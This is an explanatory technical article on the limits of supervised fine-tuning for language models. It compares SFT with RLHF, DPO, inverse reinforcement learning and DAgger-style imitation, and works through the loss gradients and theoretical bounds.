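# The Limits of Supervised Fine-Tuning for Language Models: Comparisons, Exploration and Objectives Without a Gradient

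## What supervised fine-tuning does, and the three limits ascribed to it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a language model that continues text into one that answers requests. Developers start with a pretrained model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and train it further on examples called demonstrations. Each demonstration consists of a prompt and one answer that the model should learn to reproduce. SFT usually comes first in post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining. Other stages often follow, and many of them use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours those that score well. These stages are expensive and hard to run, and people who defend the expense usually point to three limits of SFT.

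### From continuing text to answering

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs.

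A pretrained model may not answer a question at all. In the textbook chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, from the RLHF Book, the prompt "What is the capital of France?" leads to more questions, about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are common in ordinary text. The book's introduction gives a real example, in which the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base was given a sentence to continue about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped. SFT was only one part of that post-training, though it is the part that teaches the question-and-answer format.

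The training task in SFT is the same as in pretraining: predict the next token. Only the text differs. For a prompt x and an example answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the quantity that training tries to make small is

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the cross-entropy loss, where π(yₜ | …) is the probability that the model gives to the example's t-th token, given the prompt and the example's earlier tokens. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) derives it by writing the model's probability for the whole answer as the product of its token probabilities, then taking the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

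Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?", the example answer is "It is Paris", and each word is one token. The calculation below uses made-up probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Text before the token | Token in the example | Model's probability | Loss for the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| the prompt | It | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| the prompt, "It" | is | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| the prompt, "It is" | Paris | 0.25 | 1.386 |
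| **Whole answer** | | **0.10** | **2.303** |

Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, to lower the loss from 2.303. If the three probabilities rise to 0.60, 0.90 and 0.50, the whole answer has a probability of 0.27 and the loss falls to 1.309. "Paris" contributes more than half of the original loss, and the update is strongest for that token. *On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the update towards each token as proportional to how unlikely the model was to produce it. The loss reaches zero only when the model gives this exact wording a probability of 1, so any other wording, such as "The capital is Paris", would have a probability of 0.

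As the table's left-hand column shows, the text before "Paris" during training is always "It is", because it comes from the example, whatever the model would have written there itself. The standard name for this is teacher forcing, a term used in *RLSR* (2025), a paper on instruction following. In use there is no example, and the model continues from its own earlier tokens. With the probabilities above, it would open with a word other than "It" half of the time, and this demonstration doesn't show how to continue from there. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that such training may fail to correct errors that arise only in text the model has written itself. These errors can compound over a long answer, though it is less clear how often they do in practice, since pretraining has already exposed the model to an enormous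 variety of beginnings.

Researchers in robotics and control used the same method decades earlier and called it behaviour cloning. They recorded what an expert did in each situation, then trained a system by supervised learning to do the same. ALVINN, a neural network from 1988, learned to drive a van this way from a human driver. Its developers noticed that because a competent driver never strays far from the road, the recordings didn't show how to get back to it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats SFT as a close relative of behaviour cloning, because both learn from an expert's actions without any signal about how good the results are.

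### Policies, rewards and the RL loop

In control theory, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model can be treated as a policy in which the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a complete answer, so the policy is also a rule for choosing among whole answers. In these terms, training a model to copy answers and training it on scores for answers are two ways of changing the same probabilities.

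A reward is a number that scores a whole answer. Yang's Stanford lecture *Post-training* gives the example of two summaries of a news story about an earthquake in San Francisco. The summary that reports the earthquake and the minor damage gets 8.0, while the one that says the Bay Area has good weather but is prone to earthquakes gets 1.2. People can write the scoring rule by hand or train a network, called a reward model, to learn it from human or AI judgements. These judgements often take the form of preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took a model already trained with SFT to summarise, changed its output to a single number, and trained it so that the difference between two summaries' scores predicted which one a person would prefer.

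Some tasks can be graded without a judgement of taste. A verifier is a program or procedure that checks whether an answer is correct. For example, unit tests can check code, a proof checker can check the proof of a theorem, and a sum can be compared with the known result. The result of the check can serve directly as the reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. However, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that a rule-based verifier restricts training to tasks that are easy to check and have a known answer. This excludes tasks such as writing a letter of condolence.

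In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes one or more answers to a prompt, a verifier or reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. Jiang and colleagues compare the objectives of SFT and RL. SFT minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over prompts and answers from a dataset, whereas RL maximises the average reward over answers the model itself produces. Answers sampled from the model being trained are on-policy data, and answers from people or another model are off-policy.

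Each source of answers has drawbacks. Thinking Machines compares RL to playing chess without a coach, where the only feedback is who won. Learning from a stronger model's answers resembles watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions that a novice seldom reaches. RL also depends on the model producing a good answer now and then, because only the answers it produces are scored. Demonstrations have an advantage here because, as Zhao and colleagues stress, they can teach behaviour that the model would not yet reliably produce alone.

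Developers therefore tend to use both. Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, began with SFT on human-written summaries, trained a reward model on comparisons, and then ran RL against it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, applied the same sequence to many kinds of written instructions. This procedure is called RL from human feedback, or RLHF.

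### Three complaints about imitation

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, RLHF received much of the credit for its success, which raised the question of why imitation would not be enough. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, addressed this question in a lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023, available as Berkeley Talks' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman described fine-tuning on question-and-answer examples as behaviour cloning. In the same month, Goldberg (2023) asked in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* whether learning from demonstrations should be sufficient. Both argued mainly from the gap between what the writer of an example knows and what the model knows. The three limits below are more general, and part of the criticism predates ChatGPT.

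An example answer does not show how much better it is than the alternatives. Yang's lecture uses the sentence "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". A model might replace "fantasy" with "adventure", which is nearly right, or with "musical", which is wrong. If it gives "fantasy" a probability of 0.2, the loss for that token is 1.609, regardless of how the remaining 0.8 is split between the other two words. Stiennon and colleagues objected in 2020 that the loss does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. They added that it pushes a model to imitate every demonstration in the dataset, including the poor ones.

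A fixed dataset also cannot reveal a strategy that it doesn't contain. An employee who learns the way to the office by following a colleague will learn the colleague's route, but repeating it will never reveal a shorter one through the park. To find that, the employee has to try other streets and time them. RL does this through exploration, in which the model tries answers that are not in the training data and learns from their scores. A fine-tuned model can still combine parts of several demonstrations into an answer that none of them contains, and pretraining may already have supplied the missing strategy, but the dataset provides no evidence that such an answer works.

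The third limit ascribed to supervised fine-tuning is that its loss stands in for the real goal. A ten-digit telephone number with one wrong digit is 90% correct but reaches the wrong person. Cross-entropy likewise adds up the errors on individual tokens, even when only the whole answer matters. Training directly on the outcome is difficult because the usual method needs a differentiable quantity, one that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so that its gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each one. A program either passes its tests or fails, and a tiny improvement to a failing program leaves it failing. Developers therefore optimise a surrogate objective, a smooth quantity that they hope will track the one they care about. RL avoids this problem by scoring answers and then adjusting their probabilities, which requires no gradient of the score.

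RL does not necessarily optimise the real goal. Schulman (2023), in the conference talk abstract *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes RLHF as a series of approximations, each of which can move the result further from what the developers wanted. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and unit tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to write.

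### The conditions, and what counts as evidence

All three complaints concern SFT under particular conditions: a fixed set of examples, all treated as correct, each trained on separately. Many later disputes are about relaxing one of these conditions. A developer can have the model write many answers, use a verifier to remove the wrong ones and run ordinary SFT on the rest. The loss formula is unchanged, but the examples now include answers the model generated, and the verifier has added information about which answers succeed. Training on preference pairs compares answers instead of treating each one separately. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) replaces the fixed answers with ones the model itself generates, and the training signal comes from the same model with a demonstration in its prompt, which acts as the teacher. The method learned new tasks better than SFT did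 and forgot less of the old ones.

The definition of SFT changes along with the conditions. Goldberg counts any method with an external scoring function as RL, which would include SFT on verifier-filtered answers, though someone who classifies methods by their loss would call it SFT. Zhao and colleagues argue that the source of the training answers often matters more than the algebraic form of the loss. Even under the original conditions, better examples may remove a failure that critics had blamed on the loss. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that unmodified SFT generalises strongly when the prompts are varied and the demonstrations include written-out reasoning.

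The evidence on these questions comes in three forms, which settle different things. A proof can establish what the loss rewards. For instance, the formula implies that two models that assign the same probabilities to the example's tokens have the same loss, however they distribute the remaining probability. But a real network starts from pretraining and uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning one answer changes its behaviour on other prompts in ways that the formula alone does not determine.

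Controlled experiments can measure those effects if the groups differ only in the thing being tested, which is hard to achieve. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter human-feedback model to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Model size cannot explain the advantage, but the smaller model also learned from a large collection of human comparisons that the supervised one never received. The result is good evidence for the procedure as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the change of objective and how much from the extra information.

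Developers' reports cover training at full scale, which few outsiders can repeat, but they rarely include the alternative that the developer decided against. Thinking Machines quotes results from the report on Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. After SFT on another model's answers, a Qwen3 model scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. RL raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of GPU time. RL clearly helped at that point in that pipeline, but it is unclear whether more SFT examples would have helped as much. Thinking Machines' own SFT run reached 60% with 400,000 prompts. The company extrapolated that reaching 70% would take about two million prompts and roughly as much compute as the RL, but neither company tested this by training on that many.

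## Theory: what a single example leaves unsaid about alternatives and trade-offs

The first complaint about SFT is that an example does not show how much better it is than the alternatives. A short calculation makes this exact, because the loss determines how training on one example changes the scores of every other answer.

### How one example moves the other answers

A language model first computes a score for each option, which can be any number, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The function that does this, called softmax, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

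p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

Real models do this token by token, but the arithmetic is the same for a prompt with a few possible answers, each with its own score. If the demonstration is answer y, the loss is −log p_y, which equals −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(z_j). The second term changes with z_k at the rate p_k, and the first contributes −1 only when k is y. Hence

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − 1[k = y]

where 1[k = y] is 1 for the demonstrated answer and 0 for the rest. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction, so each one changes in proportion to 1[k = y] − p_k. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a more general form, p_k − q_k, in which q can be any target distribution.

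Suppose that a model gives a good answer A a probability of 0.2, a slightly flawed answer B 0.5 and a harmful answer C 0.3, and that the demonstration is A. With a step size of 1, the update raises A's score by 0.8 and lowers B's by 0.5 and C's by 0.3. It lowers B's score more than C's, although C is worse. The new probabilities are about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. A is now much more likely, but when the model gives one of the other two answers, it gives the harmful one 42% of the time, up from 37.5%. The update would be the same if B were the harmful answer and C the slightly flawed one.

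SFT lowered both B and C, so it is imprecise to say, as Goldberg did, that supervised learning provides only positive feedback, or, as others do, that SFT has no negative signal. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) restates the loss in RL terms. The token in the training example gets a positive reward and every other token gets exactly 0, losing probability only because the total must stay at 1. Here, the equivalent reward is 1/0.2 = 5 for A and 0 for B and C, which averages 1 over the model's own answers. The basic RL update moves each score by p × (reward − average), which again gives +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. B and C are both 1 below the average, so their updates differ only because their probabilities do.

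If the rewards reflected quality instead, with 1 for A, 0.8 for B and −1 for C, the average reward would be 0.3 and the scores would move by +0.14, +0.25 and −0.39, so B would rise and C would fall. SFT does have a negative signal, but its strength depends on how likely the model was to give an answer, not on how bad the answer is.

This matters less if training continues until A has a probability of 1, because B and C are then both at 0. But developers usually stop well before that, and they also care about prompts outside the dataset, where the model may have to choose between imperfect answers. Treating the scores as separate is also a simplification. A real network uses shared parameters for all its answers, so raising the probability of A can also raise that of a similarly worded B. In experiments on preference data, SFT on the preferred answers also made the rejected ones more likely.

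Cross-entropy could carry more information than this. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes plain SFT as training towards a target that puts all the probability on the demonstrated token. With a target of 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C, the same loss would move the scores by +0.5, −0.2 and −0.3, so C would fall further than B. The limit therefore comes from the target, but someone has to supply the other probabilities, and many proposed variants of SFT don't. They multiply the loss on each token by a weight, and a weight of 0.5 would halve plain SFT's three movements and still lower B faster than C. The paper's proposed method takes part of its target from a second model, the teacher, and performed best across the ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset tested. The teacher's probabilities show which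 alternatives are plausible, but not how harmful they are.

### What a comparison adds

Preference pairs provide some of the missing information. The usual way to learn from them is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive from the theory of discrete choice. A person perceives the reward of each answer with some random error and picks the one that seems higher. For a particular distribution of errors, the probability of preferring y_w to y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

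P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The loss for training a reward model is the negative logarithm of this probability:

L_BT = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If B and C both start with a reward of 0 and a person prefers B, the loss is 0.693 and the update raises B's reward by 0.5 and lowers C's by 0.5. Once B's reward is 2 higher than C's, the loss is 0.127 and another label preferring B moves each reward by only 0.12. The probability that the language model would write B or C doesn't affect the loss or the updates.

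A single label shows which response someone preferred, but not by how much. The size of the reward gap is inferred from how consistently people choose. A gap of 2 fits if 88% of them prefer B, and a gap of 0.4 fits if 60% do. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that real preference data often satisfy the model's assumptions. Comparisons also don't determine the absolute level of reward, because adding 10 to every reward for a prompt leaves all the differences unchanged.

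Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same idea to train the language model itself, without a separate reward model. It starts from the RLHF objective, the average reward minus β times the penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the SFT model. The policy that maximises this exactly is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, which is far too large to compute. But solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x), and the last term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss produces

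L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives it step by step. When the gradient is taken with respect to the output scores, the "minus current probabilities" terms from the two answers cancel. A label that prefers A to C therefore raises A's score, lowers C's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged. In the table below, the step sizes are set so that the largest change in each row is 0.8.

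| Training signal | Change in the scores of A, B, C | Probabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 |
| SFT on A | +0.8, −0.5, −0.3 | 0.46, 0.31, 0.23 |
| DPO, A preferred to C | +0.8, 0, −0.8 | 0.41, 0.46, 0.12 |
| DPO, B preferred to C | 0, +0.8, −0.8 | 0.14, 0.77, 0.09 |

The last row shows that comparisons also leave things out. Comparing the two inferior answers, B and C, makes B more likely at the expense of A, which was not part of the comparison. Lambert notes that DPO gives every pair equal weight, even though some preferences are much stronger than others. From the same starting point, the label "A over B" lowers B exactly as much as "A over C" lowers C. Only a label comparing B with C shows directly that C is worse.

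DPO also rewards widening the gap between two answers, even if the preferred one becomes less likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the loss can fall simply because the rejected answer becomes less likely. Suppose a reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. If training changes these to 0.2 and 0.01, then with β = 0.1 the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.616, although the preferred answer is half as likely as before. The total probability of all other answers rises from 0.5 to 0.79. If each answer had its own separate score, a training step on this pair could not have made the preferred answer less likely, so shared parameters must be involved.

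One remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred answer. Cho and colleagues calculate that, at common settings, the SFT term then pushes up that answer's probability at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term does, and they warn that it can dominate training. Still, the demonstration is useful here because it indicates that an answer should be likely, whereas a comparison only ranks that answer against another.

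### A price for risk

The difference is clearer when quality has more than one dimension. Let the value of an answer be its helpfulness minus w times its risk, where w is the weight a person gives to risk. A demonstration with helpfulness 7 and risk 2, written (7, 2), is compatible with any w. Its writer may not care about risk and have had no more helpful answer to offer, or may care a great deal about risk and have failed to think of a safer answer.

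Two comparisons narrow down w. If the person prefers (7, 2) to (9, 4), then 7 − 2w is greater than 9 − 4w, so w is above 1. If the person also prefers (7, 2) to (4, 0), then 7 − 2w is greater than 4, so w is below 1.5. A third comparison, between (7, 2) and (12, 6), would show whether w is above or below 1.25.

These bounds assume that people choose without error. Someone with w = 1.2 values (7, 2) at 4.6 and (9, 4) at 4.2, and under the Bradley-Terry model would pick the first only about 60% of the time, so it takes many labels to establish each bound with confidence. Still, those labels give information about w, which more demonstrations of (7, 2) would not do unless we knew something about what the writers turned down.

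### When annotators disagree

Suppose that 60% of the people who write demonstrations give risk a weight of 0.5 and the other 40% give it a weight of 3. Given the same three options, the first group writes (9, 4) and the second writes (4, 0). The average SFT loss is −0.6 log p₁ − 0.4 log p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for the two answers. This loss is lowest, at 0.673, when p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4. Giving the compromise (7, 2) a probability of 0.2, and shrinking the other two in proportion, would raise the loss to 0.896.

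SFT therefore learns the mixture. A user gets the riskier answer six times out of ten and the cautious one otherwise, regardless of what that user would want. More generally, Zeng and colleagues state that SFT minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's. This divergence heavily penalises the model for giving a low probability to anything the demonstrators write, and Sun calls the resulting behaviour mass-covering. Minimising the divergence in the opposite direction favours concentrating on one of the common answers, but that would not produce the compromise either, and computing it requires answers sampled from the model.

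Developers often want a mixture. If half the writers use British spelling and half American, a model that varies from answer to answer is better than one that averages the two. Comparisons also do not guarantee a compromise. If everyone in the example always chose the answer they valued more, 60% would prefer (9, 4) to each of the others, and a reward model trained on the pooled labels would rank it first. If their choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, they would choose (7, 2) over each of the others about 55% of the time, because the result would then depend on how strongly they feel, which the demonstrations do not record. The cautious group dislikes (9, 4) so strongly that its members would hardly ever choose it, while the first group prefers it only mildly and would choose less consistently.

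### What positive examples cannot rule out

Goldberg offers a more abstract argument for feedback. A demonstrator controls everything the learner sees, so a careless or hostile one can mislead the learner by leaving out important examples. A learner who can propose an answer and ask whether it is correct is harder to mislead, provided the teacher replies truthfully.

The idea goes back to a 1967 paper by E. Mark Gold. According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Gold compared two ways of presenting a language, treated here as a set of strings. A "text" lists every string in the language, in any order. An "informant" also includes strings outside the language and labels each string as belonging or not. The learner guesses the language after each string and succeeds if, from some point on, the guess is right and never changes.

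In one simple case where a text is not enough, every even number is an acceptable answer, and odd numbers are acceptable either up to some unknown limit or without limit. A teacher shows even numbers and the number 1 until the learner guesses that the limit is 1, then adds 3 until the learner guesses 3, then adds 5, and so on. If the learner never guesses one of these limits, the teacher adds no more odd numbers, and the learner stays wrong. If the learner guesses each limit in turn, the examples eventually include every number, so the right answer is "no limit", but the learner never settles on it. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives the general proof, which applies to any infinite sequence of ever larger sets together with the set that combines them all.

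A learner who can ask questions can simply guess "no limit" and ask about 1, 3, 5 and so on until the teacher says no. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) cites Gold's general result that labelled examples, positive and negative, are enough to learn every countable collection of languages.

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) apply this to false statements by language models. They prove that detecting whether a model ever produces a false statement is exactly as hard as identifying the language of true statements. Correct examples alone are not enough for most collections of languages, but adding labelled errors makes detection possible for every countable collection. They see this as theoretical support for RLHF.

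The support is weaker than it looks, because a model can answer questions correctly without finding the exact boundary between right and wrong. In the case above, a learner could give a new even number every time and never make a mistake. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that generating valid strings is possible for strictly more classes of languages than identifying them is, because a generator can stay inside a safe part of the language. Such a learner would lack breadth, since it would never give an odd number, even if odd numbers were also correct.

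Johnson raises a different objection, that the theorem requires success on every possible sequence of examples, including ones no normal learner would meet, and counts a nearly right guess as a failure. Johnson compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which rules out a calculator that can settle every truth of arithmetic but causes no trouble for real calculators. Replacing the hostile teacher with random examples doesn't by itself remove the problem, since Karbasi and colleagues say their results also hold in that setting. But SFT starts from a pretrained model, whose training data includes bug reports, corrections and marked exam answers.

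SFT can also use negative examples. For instance, the prompt can contain a statement and the target answer can be "false". Karbasi and colleagues mention work in which fine-tuning on text with annotated hallucinations made models better at detecting them. The theorem is about the information in the examples, and cross-entropy can use labelled errors if the dataset includes them.

### Reading comparisons into demonstrations

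Some researchers reply that demonstrations already contain comparisons, because writing one answer means not writing others. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from this idea and looks for a reward r that would explain the expert's actions, instead of copying them. In one common version, the expert chooses answer y to prompt x with probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)), and training adjusts r to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

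This works surprisingly well on the price of risk. Suppose the writer of (7, 2) is known to have considered (9, 4) and (4, 0) too. The probability of the choice is then

exp(7 − 2w) / [exp(7 − 2w) + exp(9 − 4w) + exp(4)]

which is highest at w = 1.25, halfway between the bounds that the two comparisons gave. One demonstration has provided an estimate of w, though an uncertain one, since even there the model gives the choice a probability of only 0.45.

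All of this depends on knowing which options the writer considered. If (9, 4) never occurred to the writer, we can't infer anything about their attitude to risk from its absence. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the method assumes the full menu of options is known, and plain SFT data don't include that menu.

Some methods use the model's own answers as the missing options. One of them, SPIN, treats the demonstration as the winner and an answer sampled from the model as the loser, then trains on a loss similar to that of DPO. The first step adds little to SFT. It raises A and lowers each sampled loser, so the average changes to A, B and C are proportional to +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3, exactly as in SFT. B falls faster than C because the model produces it more often. Later steps differ from SFT, but the labels still come from the assumption that the demonstration is better, and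 nobody has compared B with C.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version that needs no samples. It adds a term to the SFT loss that ties the log-probability of each token to a learned estimate of how good the text is before and after it. With the term's weight set to zero, the method is ordinary SFT. On summaries and school mathematics, using T5 models, the inverse RL methods performed slightly better than plain SFT and gave more varied answers, so a fixed set of demonstrations contains more information than plain SFT extracts. The alternatives in this method are known, because they are the tokens in the model's vocabulary, but a writer who picks one word has hardly weighed it against tens of thousands of others.

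### Putting the trade-off into the prompt

Another approach keeps the SFT loss and adds scores to the data. In SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context, the prompt includes ratings of the answer that follows. A training example might consist of a question, the words "helpfulness 9, risk 4" and an answer with those ratings. After training, the user or developer writes the desired ratings into the prompt. This approach is also called conditional SFT, and Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) include it alongside DPO in their open-source training software, *OpenRLHF*.

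This helps with the disagreement between annotators. The answers (9, 4) and (4, 0) now follow different prompts, so the model no longer has to mix them at a fixed rate of 60 to 40. Harmful answers also become useful. With "risk 9" in the prompt, C shows the model what a high-risk answer looks like, whereas plain SFT on C would teach it to give answers like C.

Unlike plain demonstrations, the data must include a rating on each dimension for every answer, from people or from a model trained on their ratings, and the answers must be varied enough for the ratings to differ. Even then, training does not determine w. Someone has to choose which ratings to request when the model is in use, without knowing which combinations are possible for a given question. The training data may contain no answer rated "helpfulness 9, risk 0", and the loss does not determine how the model should respond to a request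 for one.

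## Theory: what imitation can guarantee, and what exploration adds

A single example shows little about its alternatives, but developers train models on thousands of examples. How close a model can get to the expert who produced them depends on what happens when it writes whole answers by itself.

### When small errors grow

Suppose a model trained on an expert's answers picks a wrong token with probability ε at each step, as long as the text so far is the expert's. If mistakes didn't affect later tokens, an answer of T tokens would contain Tε mistakes on average. But the model continues from text that includes its mistakes. In the worst case, that text is unlike anything in training, and the model gets every later token wrong too. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the expected number of mistakes can then grow with the square of the length,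 up to T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, an answer would contain 0.1 mistakes on average if mistakes didn't affect later tokens. If the first mistake makes every later token wrong too, the average is 4.9. Doubling the length to 200 tokens raises that average to 18.8, almost four times as high.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to an example of this growth in sequence prediction. The cause is the same mismatch between training and use that teacher forcing creates in SFT.

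Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on a recording of the expert performing the task. Then the learner performs the task, and the expert labels every situation the learner gets into with the action the expert would have taken. These labels join the dataset, the learner trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. For ALVINN's van, the dataset would come to include views from the edge of the road, along with the steering needed to get back. On-policy distillation adapts the idea to language models by having a stronger model judge each token the student writes.

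With DAgger, the extra loss is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the length T. If a single wrong action is fatal, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's advantage disappears. In a proof, an expert can easily recover from a clumsy early phrase, but may not recover from a false assumption unless they would notice it and start again.

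### A guarantee that does not depend on length

These results made imitation from a fixed dataset look inherently worse than interaction with the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this does not follow if training uses the cross-entropy loss, which they call log loss. They assume that all n demonstrations come from one expert policy, π\*, and that the class Π of policies which training could produce includes π\*. This second assumption is known as realizability. If π̂ is the policy in Π with the lowest loss on the demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ

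D²(P_π̂, P_π\*) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

P_π is the distribution of complete answers that a policy π writes on its own, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. δ is the accepted probability that the demonstrations are unrepresentative enough for the bound to fail. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and Q, the sum over all possible answers y of (√P(y) − √Q(y))². It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 2 if they have no answer in common. The length of the answers does not appear in the bound.

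If the expert always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a similar bound holds for the reward:

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where J is a policy's average reward and R the largest reward an answer can get. Suppose that answers either pass (1) or fail (0), and that there are a million policies in the class and 10,000 demonstrations. With δ = 0.05, the model passes at most 1.4 percentage points less often than the expert, whether the answers have a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand.

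This is compatible with the T²ε result, which takes ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra work out how small ε becomes. Cross-entropy is summed over the whole answer, so minimising it fits the probabilities of whole answers, and training on n demonstrations limits the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in an answer. If that chance is c, the error rate per token is only about c/T, and T²ε becomes cT. The remaining factor of T matters only if each token has a separate reward, so that R grows with the length. Foster, Block and Misra also prove that under these assumptions no interactive method, including DAgger, does better on every problem.

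The bound's numerical value means little for a real network. A billion parameters of 16 bits each give a log |Π| of about 11 billion, so the bound would rule nothing out with fewer than about 90 billion demonstrations. The bound is more useful for showing how the error changes with length, though even this depends on the network using the same parameters at every position, as language models do. Experts who vary their answers, as human writers do, are also harder to imitate. The guaranteed error then shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

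Foster, Block and Misra tested the prediction by training networks to copy others of the same design. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, longer runs did not significantly widen the gap to the expert. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, the gap grew with length. They attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complicated expert, which meant that log |Π| was also growing.

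### Experts the model cannot represent

Realizability is doubtful when a small model learns from a much larger one, and without it the dependence on length can return. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that even if some policy in Π is at a squared distance d from the expert, next-token training can settle on one at about d × T. No loss that adds up separate terms for each token can avoid a factor of this order. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid it, so the limit comes from the loss, not the data. But extracting that information is computationally hard, at least for a simple class of models and under a standard cryptographic assumption.

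A different problem can arise even when a whole answer is treated as a single step. Suppose a large model solves a kind of problem in one line, which a small model can't do reliably, and writes out all the steps in only one answer in 1,000. The small model could learn the long version but hardly ever sees it. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that the number of demonstrations may have to grow in proportion to this factor of 1,000, even though the large model is always right and the small model could be too.

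The student can instead write the answers itself and learn the probability the expert assigns to each. Zhang, Gai and colleagues prove that this works if the expert's probabilities follow the reward, or depart from it only in ways that do not favour a worse student policy over a better one. For example, an expert's preference for one-line solutions does no harm if it equally penalises every policy the student might learn.

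They illustrate the condition with an example in which answers are points on a plane, and those above the horizontal axis earn a reward of 1. The expert's answers scatter around (−2, 2). A student that can only centre its answers on the vertical axis gets closest to the expert at (0, 2) and succeeds 97.7% of the time. A second student, which can only centre its answers on the diagonal where both coordinates are equal, gets closest at (0, 0) and succeeds half the time, although it would have matched the first student's success rate at (2, 2).

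In some of the language-model experiments, the expert was trained with RL from the student's own starting model, so the student could represent it. In those cases, SFT on the expert's answers was enough to match it, and on-policy distillation gave no further improvement.

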